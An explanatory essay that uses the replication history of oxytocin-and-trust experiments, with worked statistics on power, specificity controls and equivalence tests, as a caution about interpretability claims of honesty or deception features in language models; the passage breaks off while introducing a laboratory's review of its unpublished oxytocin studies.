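# Oxytocin and trust research as a warning for claims about honesty, deception and empathy features in AI models

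## How researchers look for a mechanism of trust in people and of honesty in language models

Oxytocin is a hormone and brain signalling molecule that all mammals produce. It drives the contractions of childbirth and the release of breast milk, and it influences some social behaviour in animals. In 2005 a group led from the University of Zurich reported that men who inhaled oxytocin from a nasal spray entrusted more money to strangers, and the hormone soon gained a public reputation as the chemical basis of trust. Later attempts to repeat the finding mostly failed. According to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, a team that included one of the original researchers confirmed an effect in August 2026, but only for men with a low disposition to trust.

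Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what neural networks compute internally, now make similar claims. They report finding signals for honesty, deception, empathy or altruism inside language models, the systems behind chatbots. If these reports are right, a developer could catch a model lying by inspecting its internal computations, or make it more honest by adjusting them. Oxytocin research is a useful warning because it also began with a real measurement and a plausible story, and its errors are now fairly well understood.

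### From voles to volunteers

There was good evidence from animals that oxytocin prompts maternal care. Virgin female rats normally avoid pups, but when researchers injected oxytocin into their brains in the late 1970s, the rats began caring for pups within hours. The review *Conserved and differing functions of the endocrine system across different social systems* reports that this result has not always replicated across strains of rat, although experiments with drugs that block the hormone also suggest that it prompts care in mothers that have just given birth.

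Other evidence came from prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs. In *Oxytocin administered centrally facilitates formation of a partner preference* (1994), Williams, Insel and colleagues implanted females with pumps that released either oxytocin or an inert fluid. Each female spent six hours with a male, then could choose between him and a stranger. Females that received 10 or 100 nanograms of oxytocin an hour into the brain preferred the familiar male, while those given the inert fluid did not. Oxytocin delivered under the skin had no effect, and a drug that blocks the oxytocin receptor inhibited the preference. The experimenters therefore knew how much oxytocin they had delivered to the brain and could inhibit its effect.

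More recently, however, *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026) notes that voles bred without the oxytocin receptor still come to prefer their partners, though later than normal voles do. Oxytocin seems to help pair bonding without being necessary for it.

In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (2005), Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues reasoned that because oxytocin lets animals overcome their natural avoidance of one another, it might also promote approach in humans, including trust. This was a fair hypothesis, but the animal work did not favor it over others. In *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?* (2015), Nave, Camerer and McCullough point out that researchers had also linked the hormone to maternal aggression and to the avoidance of pathogens, either of which might make a person warier of strangers.

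Researchers cannot put pumps into volunteers' brains, so most give oxytocin as a nasal spray. They randomly assign people to receive the hormone or a placebo, so any difference in behaviour between the groups can count as an effect of the hormone, provided that enough of it reaches the brain, which is disputed. Others measure oxytocin in the blood and check whether people with more of it behave more trustingly. This can show only a correlation, and the blood level may be a poor guide to what happens in the brain. A third group compares people with different variants of the gene for the oxytocin receptor. Researchers commonly study more than ten variants, which raises the risk of false positives. Nave and colleagues calculate that testing ten at the usual threshold, which allows a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive in each test, gives a more than 40 per cent chance of at least one false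 positive. One team found a link in 108 people that did not reappear among 684 Swedish twins.

### Measuring trust with money

Most experiments on trust use the trust game, which comes from economics. An anonymous investor and trustee each start with, for example, 12 units of money. The investor may send some of it to the trustee, and the experimenter triples that amount. The trustee then decides how much to return. If the investor sends 8 units, he has 4 left and the trustee has 36. If the trustee then returns 18, both end up with more than they started with, but if he returns nothing, the investor has only 4. A purely selfish trustee would return nothing, and an investor who foresaw this would send nothing, yet most investors send money and most trustees return some. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust and the amount returned to measure trustworthiness.

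An investor might also send money because he likes taking risks. To rule this out, experimenters add a risk game, which offers the same choice of amounts but replaces the trustee with a random mechanism. If oxytocin raises transfers in the trust game but not in the risk game, it has not simply made people more willing to take risks. The risk game is a specificity control, a comparison task on which results should not change if an intervention affects only the claimed trait.

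Effect size, measured as Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two group means divided by their common standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals scatter around the mean. If the oxytocin group sends 9 units on average, the placebo group sends 8, and the standard deviation is 3, then *d* is (9 − 8)/3, or about 0.33. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A study with 30 people in each group has roughly a one in four chance of detecting a *d* of 0.33, and would need about 140 in each group to reach the customary 80 per cent power.

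Low statistical power leads studies to exaggerate effects as well as miss them. In the example, a study with 30 people per group reaches statistical significance only if it observes a difference of at least about 1.5 units, which is 50% larger than the true one. The small studies that reach significance, which journals prefer to publish, therefore overstate the effect. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues name low power and hypotheses formed after seeing the results among the problems that made the field's evidence unclear. One of those colleagues, Ernst Fehr, also co-wrote the 2005 paper.

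One remedy is the registered report, a study whose hypotheses and planned analysis a journal or review body accepts before anyone collects the data. This prevents researchers from changing the hypothesis to fit the outcome, and journals from rejecting the study because the outcome is dull. Declerck, Boone and colleagues (2020) used this format to repeat the trust experiment in *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust*.

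### The "moral molecule"

The 2005 paper made a narrower claim than the one it became known for. Kosfeld and colleagues found that trustees who had inhaled oxytocin returned no more money than the others, and they concluded that the hormone "does not increase the general inclination to behave prosocially". The wider claim owes most to Paul Zak, an economist at Claremont Graduate University and one of the paper's five authors. In a talk of July 2011, *Trust, morality -- and oxytocin?*, Zak called oxytocin "the moral molecule" and held it responsible for trust, empathy and other feelings that keep a society stable. The talk has had some 1.9 million views, and TED, which hosts it, now attaches a notice that other scientists have challenged its claims. Zak published a book in 2012, and the Taipei Times (2012) reprinted a profile by the journalist Oliver Burkeman in which Zak recommended at least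 eight hugs a day. A Florida company, Vero Labs, sold a spray named "Liquid Trust" to salespeople and single men, at a price that The Conversation's *The dark side of the love drug* gives as $29.95 for two weeks' supply. Buyers were to spray it on themselves so that other people would trust them, but in the Zurich experiment it was the people who took the hormone who became more trusting. Sachs (2026), in *Does this chemical really make you fall in love?*, reports that Google searches for "oxytocin nasal spray" rose by 5000 per cent between 2004 and 2011.

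Objections came early. In *Why the hype about oxytocin is dangerous* (2012), published in the Bangor Daily News, the science writer Ed Yong described experiments in which oxytocin increased envy and favouritism, and reported that parents were buying it online to treat their children. Zak replied in an interview with Friedman (2013), in *A New Understanding on the Impact of Pseudoscience*, that his public appearances were illustrations meant to arouse curiosity and that the laboratory work was separate and rigorous. That may be true, but the public saw only the illustrations. The psychologist Shelley Taylor, quoted in Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?*, objected to the hormone's popular name, saying, "It's never a good idea to map a psychological profile onto a hormone".

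### Reading and changing a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one word or word fragment at a time. For each fragment, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the list that the previous layer produced. In a real model each list has thousands of entries, but two entries are enough to show the methods.

Suppose a researcher collects many honest answers and many lies from a model, and the activations average (3, 1) for the honest answers and (1, 2) for the lies. The difference between the averages, (2, −1), is a direction, which is a vector in the space of activations along which a property varies, here honesty. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict such a property from activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adds up the results. The average honest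 answer then scores 2×3 − 1×1 = 5 and the average lie scores 2×1 − 1×2 = 0, so a sensible cut-off is 2.5. A new answer with activations (2, 2) scores 2, so the probe classifies it as a lie.

Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model generates text, to change its behaviour. If the researcher adds half the direction, (1, −0.5), to the activations (2, 2), they become (3, 1.5) and the score rises to 4.5, well on the honest side. The later layers then compute from the altered activations. The higher score is not evidence that the model has become more honest, because adding the direction always raises the score. Researchers can only tell from the generated text whether the model now answers more honestly, has merely become more formal, or has started to produce nonsense.

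A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, without the researcher choosing a property in advance. For two activations, the dictionary might hold three features, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). The activations (2, 2) could be written as 2A + 2B, but training favors 2C because it uses only one feature. The average honest answer becomes 2A + C and the average lie becomes B + C. The features have no names at first. A person, or often another language model, looks at the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a feature label, a short description of what the feature is thought to represent. If the passages for C happen to be about swindlers, the label may well be "deception", even though C is equally active in the average honest answer and the average lie.

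Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two honest answers, the positive examples, score 5 and 3, and two lies score 4 and 0. The honest answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of an honest answer and a lie, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.0. A probe's AUROC on the kinds of lie in the test may not hold for other kinds.

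*Representation Engineering* (2023), an early and much-imitated example of this work, reports a "consistent internal concept of truthfulness" in language models, uses it to detect lies, and then alters the models' activations to make them more honest. The evidence for the last step was the best score anyone had reached at the time on TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which popular misconceptions can lead a model to give false answers. But TruthfulQA measures how often answers are true, so a model could score higher by retrieving facts more reliably while remaining just as ready to assert what it internally represents as false. *Do You Trust Me?* (2026) studies "perceived trustworthiness", which is readers' judgement of whether a text is sincere. A model may well encode how sincere a text looks to people, but that is different from whether people should trust the model, even though "trustworthiness"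 can refer to both.

### What the two fields have in common

In both fields, researchers name a measurable signal after a social virtue or vice, and the name then implies claims that the measurement may not support. The methods are also roughly similar. Steering is like the nasal spray, because the researcher intervenes and watches the behaviour. A probe is closer to the blood test, since it measures a quantity that correlates with the behaviour but may not help cause it. A steering experiment also needs a control like the risk game, to show that the added vector changes honesty and not just tone, caution or length.

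Published warnings about interpretability mostly take their examples from fields other than oxytocin research. The fullest of them, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard methods found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It covers psychology's replication crisis in one short paragraph, which includes registered reports among the resulting reforms. Its term for the problem with names is "estimand/claim mismatch", which means that researchers measure one quantity but make a claim about another. In its example, researchers find that a probe can read a concept from a network and report this as evidence that the network computes that concept.

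Brain imaging is the natural comparison for methods that only read a model's activations, but oxytocin research is arguably a better one for interventions meant to make a subject more honest or generous, because it also involved changing something inside the subject and measuring what the subject did. Little published work develops this comparison, and it will certainly fail in places. A researcher who adds a vector to a model's activations knows exactly how much was added and where, while one who gives a volunteer a nasal spray doesn't know this about the oxytocin. The AI researcher can also easily repeat the experiment a thousand times, or run the same analysis on a network with random weights, where there is nothing to find. A given AI study may therefore avoid the small samples and uncertain doses of oxytocin research but still have all of its loose naming and missing controls, so each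 study has to be judged on its details.

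## The 2005 trust experiment and the attempts to repeat it

### What the investors did

For the 2005 experiment, Kosfeld and colleagues recruited 194 healthy male students in Zurich, 128 for the trust game and 66 for the risk game. Each man took three puffs of spray in each nostril, which together contained either 24 international units of oxytocin or the same liquid without the hormone. The sprays were assigned at random, and neither the men nor the experimenters knew who got which. The games began fifty minutes after the men took the spray.

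In the meantime the men filled in questionnaires and spent five minutes at tables in a rest area, where they could talk to one another. The experimenters included this break because animal research suggested that oxytocin needs a social setting to affect behaviour. They also told the men that nobody would play with anyone from his own table. The break matters for interpreting later attempts to repeat the experiment.

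The researchers excluded 12 men who had used the spray wrongly and four who did not believe that their opponent was human. That left 58 investors in the trust game, 29 given oxytocin and 29 given placebo. Each investor had 12 units of money, worth 0.40 Swiss francs each, and could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them to a trustee. He made this choice four times, with a different trustee each time, and did not learn between rounds what the trustees had returned. The average of his four transfers counted as one observation.

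Investors who had inhaled oxytocin sent 9.6 units on average, and those who had inhaled the placebo sent 8.1. Thirteen of the 29 men in the oxytocin group sent everything all four times, compared with six of the 29 in the placebo group. Kosfeld and colleagues tested the difference by ranking all the investors by how much they sent, and obtained a one-sided *p* of 0.029. This means that if oxytocin had no effect, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would occur 2.9% of the time. Counting gaps in either direction, as they did in their other comparisons between groups, doubles the probability to 0.058, just above the customary threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test is defensible when researchers have predicted the direction, but the most famous result in the field met the threshold only because the test was one-sided.

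The team checked several rival explanations. Oxytocin did not measurably change the men's mood or calmness. It also did not change how much the trustees returned, which was evidence against a general increase in generosity. After every transfer, the investors stated how much they expected to get back, and their answers did not differ significantly between the groups. Kosfeld and colleagues therefore suggested that oxytocin had weakened betrayal aversion, the dislike of being cheated by a person beyond the dislike of losing money.

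### How much 58 investors can show

The gap of 1.5 units, divided by a standard deviation of about 3, gives Cohen's *d* of roughly 0.5. Psychologists usually call this a medium-sized effect. Suppose that it is the true effect. With *n* people in each group, the expected gap, measured in standard errors (the typical size of the error that chance puts into an estimate), is

*d* × √(*n*/2) = 0.5 × √(29/2) ≈ 1.90.

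For a two-sided test to reach significance, the gap must be about 1.96 standard errors, or slightly more in groups this small. The experiment would therefore have reached significance about 47 per cent of the time with a two-sided test and about 60 per cent with a one-sided test. If the true *d* were 0.2, the two-sided figure would fall to about 12 per cent.

The original result could easily be a chance overestimate of a much smaller effect. But even if the published effect were correct, an exact repeat with 58 investors would fail to detect it about half the time, so one failed repeat of that size would be weak evidence against it.

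### Trust or risk?

The paper's wider importance came from its claim that oxytocin affects trust specifically, not willingness to take risks in general. The risk game, which 61 other men played, was meant to show this. Its random mechanism reproduced the returns that real trustees had made in the trust game, so the investors faced the same odds without a person on the other side. Oxytocin did not change their average transfers.

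| Game | Oxytocin: mean (standard deviation), men | Placebo: mean (standard deviation), men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 9.6 (2.8), 29 | 8.1 (3.1), 29 | 1.5 |
| Risk | 7.5 (3.3), 31 | 7.5 (3.4), 30 | 0.0 |

An effect in one row and none in the other looks like specificity. But each difference is only an estimate, and the claim requires the two effects to differ from each other by more than chance would explain. The squared standard error of a difference between two means is the sum of each group's squared standard deviation divided by its size. For the trust game this gives

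2.8²/29 + 3.1²/29 ≈ 0.60,

and for the risk game

3.3²/31 + 3.4²/30 ≈ 0.74.

The two effects come from separate groups of men, so their squared standard errors add up to 1.34, and the standard error of the difference is the square root of that, about 1.16. The effects differ by 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 units, which is 1.5/1.16 ≈ 1.3 standard errors. If oxytocin had the same effect in both games, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.8 to 3.8 units. So the effect may have been entirely specific to trust, but the data are also compatible with a slightly larger effect on risk-taking than on trust. This calculation uses the published means and standard deviations, and a rank test on the raw data could give a somewhat different figure.

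Kosfeld and colleagues instead compared the two groups that had taken oxytocin, the men in the trust game and the men in the risk game, and found a clear difference (*p* = 0.010). These groups differed by 9.6 − 7.5 = 2.1 units. But men on placebo also sent more in the trust game than in the risk game, 8.1 against 7.5, so 0.6 of the 2.1 units was not due to oxytocin. Subtracting it leaves the same 1.5 units as before, with the same large standard error.

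They also tested for differences among several groups at once. The two risk groups and the placebo trust group did not differ significantly, but adding the oxytocin trust group made the result significant (*p* = 0.035). They concluded that only the men in this last group behaved differently. With groups of about 30, though, a test can miss a sizeable difference, so the lack of a significant result among the first three groups does not show that they were alike. The experiment had 119 men, but it would have needed about 560 (140 in each of the four groups) to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 1.5 units between the two effects.

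None of this means that oxytocin affected risk-taking rather than trust. The risk game was a good control, better than most later studies had, but the team had too few participants to get a firm answer from it. Later evidence is mixed. A 2008 brain-scanning experiment by Thomas Baumgartner and others, including three of the 2005 authors, again found no effect of oxytocin in the risk game. In a 2010 experiment by Moira Mikolajczak and others, 60 people played with supposed online partners and with a computer that returned money at random. Oxytocin raised transfers to partners whose descriptions made them seem reliable, but Nave and colleagues point out that the largest effect was in the game against the computer. When they reanalysed the data using each person's transfers to the computer as a measure of attitude to risk, the effect on trust disappeared. They also concede that the two control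 games differed, because only the Zurich investors had seen a table of the probabilities.

### Seven studies together

By 2015, six further experiments had combined the spray with some version of the trust game. In the first, Baumgartner's, the conditions closely resembled those of 2005, apart from the scanner, until players learned how their partners had behaved. Up to that point, the oxytocin group sent 7.75 units and the placebo group 7.64. The experimenters then told everyone, falsely, that half of their partners had returned nothing. The placebo group cut its transfers afterwards and the oxytocin group did not, but two later studies did not find this pattern.

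Nave and colleagues pooled all seven experiments in a meta-analysis, an average that gives more weight to more precise studies. It covered 481 people and gave a *d* of 0.077, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.124 to 0.278. This estimate is about a seventh of the effect reported in 2005 and is not distinguishable from zero. The interval excludes an average *d* of 0.5 across these experiments.

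If anything, the selection of data favoured finding that oxytocin increases trust. Nave and colleagues left out players with borderline personality disorder and games with unreliable partners, because the original researchers had suggested that oxytocin might not increase trust in those cases. They also did not correct for unpublished studies that found no effect. The 2005 study has the largest effect of the seven, and the average of the other six, recalculated from the published estimates, is almost exactly zero.

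Still, a meta-analysis of seven rather different experiments is not a clean test of any one of them. The largest negative estimate comes from an experiment by Shuxia Yao and others in which half the players were women and all the players had already met partners who cheated. When Nave and colleagues counted only games played before any such betrayal, the combined estimate rose to 0.19, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.422. This is not significant either, but the interval includes effects large enough to matter scientifically. Detecting a *d* of 0.278, the upper limit of the main estimate's interval, would take more than 400 people, almost as many as all seven experiments had together.

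### The registered replication

Declerck and colleagues, who included Ernst Fehr of the original team, set out to repeat the experiment with enough people. They thought the earlier attempts may have failed because participants generally had not met before playing, whereas the men in the 2005 experiment had met some of the other participants. If oxytocin works by making people more attentive to friendly social signals, it may have no effect on anonymous players in closed cubicles, who have no such signals to notice. They therefore registered the prediction that oxytocin would raise trust more after brief social contact than without it.

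They first ran pilot sessions with small groups to find a suitable form of contact. When participants introduced themselves by name, mentioned a hobby and shook hands, they later sent between 8.9 and 10.9 of their 12 units on average. That left oxytocin little room to raise trust (a ceiling effect). When eight men sat together for five minutes without speaking, the situation became awkward and transfers fell to 7.5 units. The researchers settled on a compromise in which eight men sat at one table for about eight minutes, filled in questionnaires and could talk if they wished.

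The main study had 677 men in Magdeburg and Antwerp. Of these, 326 had this contact and 351 never met. Half of the men took 24 units of oxytocin and half took a placebo. The researchers calculated that 83 people per group would give them a 95 per cent chance of detecting the effect reported in 2005, and each of their four groups had roughly twice that number.

The prediction failed. After adjustment for the men's general trust and attitude to risk, oxytocin raised transfers by an estimated 0.52 units among men who had not met (*p* = 0.20). Among men who had met, the estimate was 0.65 units lower, and so slightly negative. Neither the effect nor the difference between the conditions was significant, and the difference was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Declerck and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The data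 were 10 to 20 times as probable if oxytocin had no effect as under their model of an effect, depending on how large an effect they assumed in advance.

The researchers then looked for groups of men in whom the hormone might have worked. Two weeks before the experiment, the men had completed a questionnaire on how much they generally trusted other people. Among men who scored below the median and had no contact, those on placebo sent about 7.0 units and those on oxytocin sent about 1.3 units more (*p* = 0.039), an increase of almost 19 per cent. Among low scorers who had contact, there was no such increase, and the estimated effect was −0.7 units. Among men who scored above the median and had no contact, those on oxytocin sent an estimated 0.4 units less, a difference that was not significant.

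The claim that oxytocin works in distrustful men but not in others needs the same check as the claim about trust and risk. In the no-contact condition, the effects in the two groups differ by about 1.76 units. The published confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.84, so the difference is about 2.1 standard errors, which narrowly passes the usual threshold. If the 29 men who scored exactly at the median join the trusting group instead of being left out, the difference falls to about 1.9 standard errors and no longer passes. The team ran several such searches, also examining attitudes to risk, selfishness, sociability and autistic traits.

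To their credit, Declerck, Boone and colleagues write in *Oxytocin and Trust*, a plain-language account of the study, that the result "was not anticipated, and therefore should still be treated with caution". They suggest that contact may have backfired because the meeting sent unfriendly signals instead of friendly ones. In questionnaires after the game, men who had met reported feeling less connected to the others than men who had not. This explanation is plausible, but they found it after the fact, and it turns a failed prediction into a partial success.

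The contact condition also differs from the 2005 experiment in another way, which makes it hard to interpret. The Zurich students knew that they would not play with the men at their table. In the replication, the experimenters told the men that they would play with one of the seven people they had just met. After eight uncomfortable minutes with his possible partners, an investor in the replication was judging those particular men, whereas a Zurich investor was judging a stranger. Neither condition of the replication therefore reproduces the original exactly.

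### An independent team finds nothing

A group at Maastricht University, which included no member of the 2005 team, carried out the next large test. In *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, a registered report, Kroll et al. gave oxytocin or placebo to 211 people and found no evidence that the hormone increased their transfers. They then added data from 321 participants in the Declerck study, for a total of 532, and again found no effect.

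A failure to find an effect is hard to interpret, because a small or noisy study will often miss a real one. Kroll et al. therefore also used an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a stated minimum. The researcher chooses limits in advance, calculates a confidence interval around the observed effect, and declares the groups equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the limits. The study plan, *Oxytocin, individual differences, and trust game behavior* (Kroll, 2023), set the limits at a *d* of −0.33 and 0.33 and specified a 90 per cent interval.

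With 211 people, such an interval extends about 0.23 on either side of the estimate, so the test can succeed only if the observed *d* is within about 0.10 of zero. With 532 people, it extends about 0.14, so the observed *d* can be up to about 0.19 from zero. The test was inconclusive for the 211 people and succeeded for the 532. Kroll et al. concluded that any effect is too small to be of interest in most laboratory research, because few laboratories could recruit enough people to detect it.

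That conclusion depends on the limits. A reviewer of the plan called them "relatively large" and noted that the median effect in meta-analyses of oxytocin is only 0.14 (comments with the editor's decision in Espinosa, 2023, *Does oxytocin enhance pro-social behaviors?*). If the pooled test kept to the planned limits, it rules out an effect of the size reported in 2005 but does not rule out one of typical size for this field.

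Kroll et al. also tested whether oxytocin increases trust more in people with a low disposition to trust. They found no evidence that it does, or that sensitivity to reward or punishment made a difference. But Espinosa had pointed out before the study began that such a test needs far more people than a test of the average effect. Kroll replied with simulations in which the planned sample of 220 had adequate power only if oxytocin's effects in trusting and distrustful people were very different.

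### Men with a low disposition to trust

The third large study, *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, published in August 2026, comes from members of the team that had noticed the pattern. Vogt, Bengart and colleagues registered the exploratory finding as a hypothesis before collecting new data. They recruited 359 men whose questionnaire answers indicated a low disposition to trust. The men remained completely anonymous and played for real money, with 12 euros each and the same four possible transfers as in 2005.

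Men who had inhaled oxytocin sent about 15 per cent more than men who had inhaled the placebo. The difference was significant, and it remained when the researchers controlled for personality traits. This is much better evidence than the 2005 result, because the sample was six times as large and the researchers had named in advance both the group of men and the condition in which they expected an effect. Running a separate study was also the right way to test an exploratory finding from a registered replication.

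The claim became somewhat narrower before publication. In their 2025 working paper, Vogt and colleagues referred to "humans with a low disposition to trust", but the published title has "men" instead. They also changed their statement that the effect "is uniform" among distrustful people to "may be uniform".

The researchers then added 219 distrustful men from an earlier sample and found an increase of 16.9 per cent among 578 men. The 219 can help confirm the pattern only if they were not in the data where the team first noticed it. Researchers pick out a subgroup because its effect looks large, usually partly by chance, so including the same men in the later test would tend to exaggerate the effect.

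The 219 distrustful players almost certainly came from the study by Declerck and colleagues. Vogt and colleagues describe them in their abstract as "a previous sample", and the University of Zurich refers in its announcement to "a comparable earlier study" without naming it. None of the seven experiments in the 2015 meta-analysis had as many as 219 players, and Kroll et al. had only 211 people in all. Declerck and colleagues had 351 men in their anonymous condition. Three of that study's researchers, including Declerck, are among the four who wrote the 2026 paper.

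The numbers are also consistent. If the increase is 15 per cent among 359 men and 16.9 per cent among all 578, it must be about 20 per cent among the other 219, close to the 19 per cent that follows from the exploratory analysis of 2020. However, splitting the 351 anonymous men at the median would give about 180 distrustful ones, not 219, so the researchers presumably set the cutoff higher on the scale when they pooled the data.

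The 16.9 per cent figure is therefore very probably not an independent test, so it should not count as a second confirmation. The independent evidence is the 15 per cent figure from the 359 new men.

### Can both recent studies be right?

The results of Kroll et al. and Vogt et al. are easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest. One team reports that oxytocin has no meaningful effect on trust, whatever a person's disposition to trust. The other reports a clear effect in men with a low disposition to trust.

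The equivalence test applied to the average effect across all participants. If the distrustful men in the 2026 study resembled those of 2020, who sent about 7 units on placebo with a standard deviation of around 4, an increase of 15 per cent would be about 1 unit, or a *d* of roughly 0.25. If half of all men responded this much and the other half not at all, the average effect would be about 0.13, well inside the test's limits of ±0.33, so both teams could have measured correctly.

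The finding that baseline trust made no difference is a more direct contradiction, but it is weak evidence. If the true *d* were 0.25 in distrustful men and zero in the rest, a study of 211 people would have only about a 15 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold. Kroll et al. used a stricter threshold, so their chance was lower.

The two teams also set up the game differently. Kroll et al. had their participants meet before playing, as in 2005, while Vogt and colleagues kept theirs anonymous. The 321 participants whose data Kroll et al. reused from the earlier study probably met too, since that number is close to the 326 men in its contact condition. In the exploratory analysis of 2020, the effect in distrustful men appeared only without contact, so Kroll et al. may have looked for it in a setting where it does not occur.

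This would make the results consistent, but it would weaken the original claim. Kosfeld and colleagues let their participants meet because they expected oxytocin to need a social setting, and Declerck and colleagues registered the same expectation. If the effect requires that players never meet, the 2026 result is a new finding about a narrower group under different conditions, not really a confirmation of the 2005 result. The original result, in unselected students who had sat and talked together, would remain unexplained. It could have been due to chance or have depended on whether participants met their own partners or other people.

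Vogt and colleagues also call the effect "selective", but they recruited only distrustful men, so their new data cannot show that trusting men respond less. For that they must rely on the exploratory comparison from 2020, which had a borderline result. The 2005 paper had a similar weakness, because the researchers found an effect in one condition but did not adequately test whether it was larger than the effect in the other.

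The researchers' own results give some reason to doubt that the effect depends on a man's disposition to trust. In the 2020 data, the estimated effect of oxytocin in the anonymous condition grew steadily as the disposition to trust fell. If that trend were real, the most distrustful of the 359 men should have responded most strongly, but the researchers found no sign that they did. All men below some level of trust may respond alike, or the study may have been too small to find the trend among men who were all fairly similar. But the effect would also be uniform within the group if oxytocin affected all men equally, whatever their disposition.

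The game itself could make oxytocin appear to work only on distrustful men. In the anonymous condition of 2020, trusting men on placebo already sent about 9.7 of their 12 units. Many of them must have sent everything, and oxytocin cannot raise a transfer that is already at the maximum. This ceiling, which Declerck and colleagues tried to avoid in their pilot sessions, may have hidden an effect in this half of the sample. A game with a larger endowment or a less attractive investment would help to show whether the hormone works only on distrustful men or also works on trusting men in a way the original game could not detect.

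No one knows why the hormone would have this effect, either. In the university's announcement, Fehr suggests that it may strengthen the expectation that others will cooperate, or reduce the fear of being cheated. The 2005 data are some evidence against the first idea, because investors on oxytocin did not expect higher returns, but with 29 men per group that finding was also weak. Both ideas also assume that enough of the spray reaches the brain.

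For now, the most reasonable reading is that oxytocin does not noticeably increase trust in men in general, but probably increases the amount of money that distrustful men send to anonymous strangers by about 15 per cent. A team with no stake in the result needs to repeat the second finding. To show that the effect is limited to distrustful men, that team would have to recruit trusting men as well. If the true *d* is 0.25 in distrustful men and zero in the others, an experiment would need about 2,000 men for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The three recent studies had fewer than 1,300 participants in total.

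## The sealed-envelope experiment, small samples and unpublished results

### An envelope full of secrets

The strongest reported effect of oxytocin on trust came from a test that put confidential information at stake instead of money. A laboratory at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium devised it because people who send more money to a stranger in the trust game may have become careless with money rather than more trusting. Mikolajczak, Pinon and colleagues (2010) described the test in *Oxytocin not only increases trust when money is at stake*. The participants were the same 60 men who had played the laboratory's version of the trust game against online partners and a computer.

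Each man filled in a questionnaire about his sexual practices and fantasies and put it in an envelope. The experimenter promised not to read the answers, which a colleague would process with an optical reader. He also told each man that he could seal the envelope and tape it. Leaving the envelope open counted as the most trusting response, and sealing and taping it as the least trusting.

Of the 30 men on placebo, 24 (80 per cent) sealed and taped their envelopes, compared with two of the 30 on oxytocin (7 per cent). The difference gives a Cohen's *d* of 2.29, more than four times the effect in the 2005 trust experiment. The abstract describes the men on oxytocin as "44 times more trusting", which is apparently an odds ratio. On oxytocin, 18 men left the envelope open and 12 did not, while on placebo one man left it open and 29 did not, so the odds ratio is (18/12)/(1/29), or 43.5. If one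 more man on placebo had left his envelope open, the ratio would have been 21.

The effect was so large that the laboratory planned to use the task in other experiments to check that the hormone was working. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports that when the laboratory did this, it found no effect of oxytocin in either of two repetitions. In the first, 95 men answered questions about the experimenter's competence, including his three greatest flaws, instead of questions about sex. The second used the sexual questionnaire again, with 61 men. The counts below follow from the published means and standard deviations.

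| Experiment | Oxytocin: taped / only sealed / open | Placebo: taped / only sealed / open |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 original | 2 / 10 / 18 | 24 / 5 / 1 |
| First repetition | 4 / 33 / 10 | 7 / 25 / 16 |
| Second repetition | 2 / 26 / 4 | 4 / 17 / 8 |

The laboratory calculated that 14 participants would have been enough to detect an effect as large as the original. The two repetitions together gave a *d* of −0.12 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.43 to 0.19), which rules out a large effect but not a small one.

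### What the experimenter knew

The original experiment was single-blind: the experimenter knew who had received oxytocin, but the participants did not. Both repetitions were double-blind. A colleague covered the labels, numbered the bottles, and kept the list of which was which until the experiment was over.

Lane and colleagues consider several explanations for the original result, including chance, a real but much smaller effect, and unintended influence by an experimenter who knew which men had taken the hormone. A gap of 24 to two would almost never arise in groups of 30 if oxytocin did nothing, and a small real effect does not explain it either. Unintended influence is the most plausible of the three, especially in this task, because the experimenter was also the person whose promise each man had to trust. A slightly warmer manner towards the oxytocin group might have been enough to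 produce the gap.

The blogger Neuroskeptic pointed out in *More Doubts Over The Oxytocin And Trust Theory* that men on placebo behaved quite differently in the repetitions. Most still sealed their envelopes, but only about 15 per cent added tape, compared with 80 per cent in 2010. Both placebo groups inhaled the same inactive liquid, so oxytocin cannot account for the difference, which remains unexplained.

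The results for the men on oxytocin also changed, in the opposite direction. In 2010, 60 per cent left their envelopes open, but only 21 and 13 per cent did in the repetitions. One of the 2010 groups was therefore more distrustful, and the other more trusting, than any later group. Lane and colleagues had moved from a psychology laboratory to a university hospital, and a woman handled the envelopes in the second repetition, but such changes would more naturally shift both groups the same way. An experimenter who treated the two groups differently could have pushed them apart, though this is an inference from the pattern, and there is no direct evidence of how he behaved.

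If the experimenter treated the groups differently, a larger sample would not have helped, because a significance test accounts only for chance, not for this kind of bias. Testing 600 men instead of 60 would have made the researchers even more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

### The file drawer

The failed repetitions led the laboratory to review the rest of its oxytocin research. In *Is there a Publication Bias in Behavioural Intranasal Oxytocin Research on Humans?* (2016), Lane, Luminet and colleagues reported all eight of the laboratory's oxytocin studies from 2009 to 2014. The studies covered 453 people and used 25 tasks to measure 13 outcomes, including trust, compassion, guilt, jealousy and sleep.

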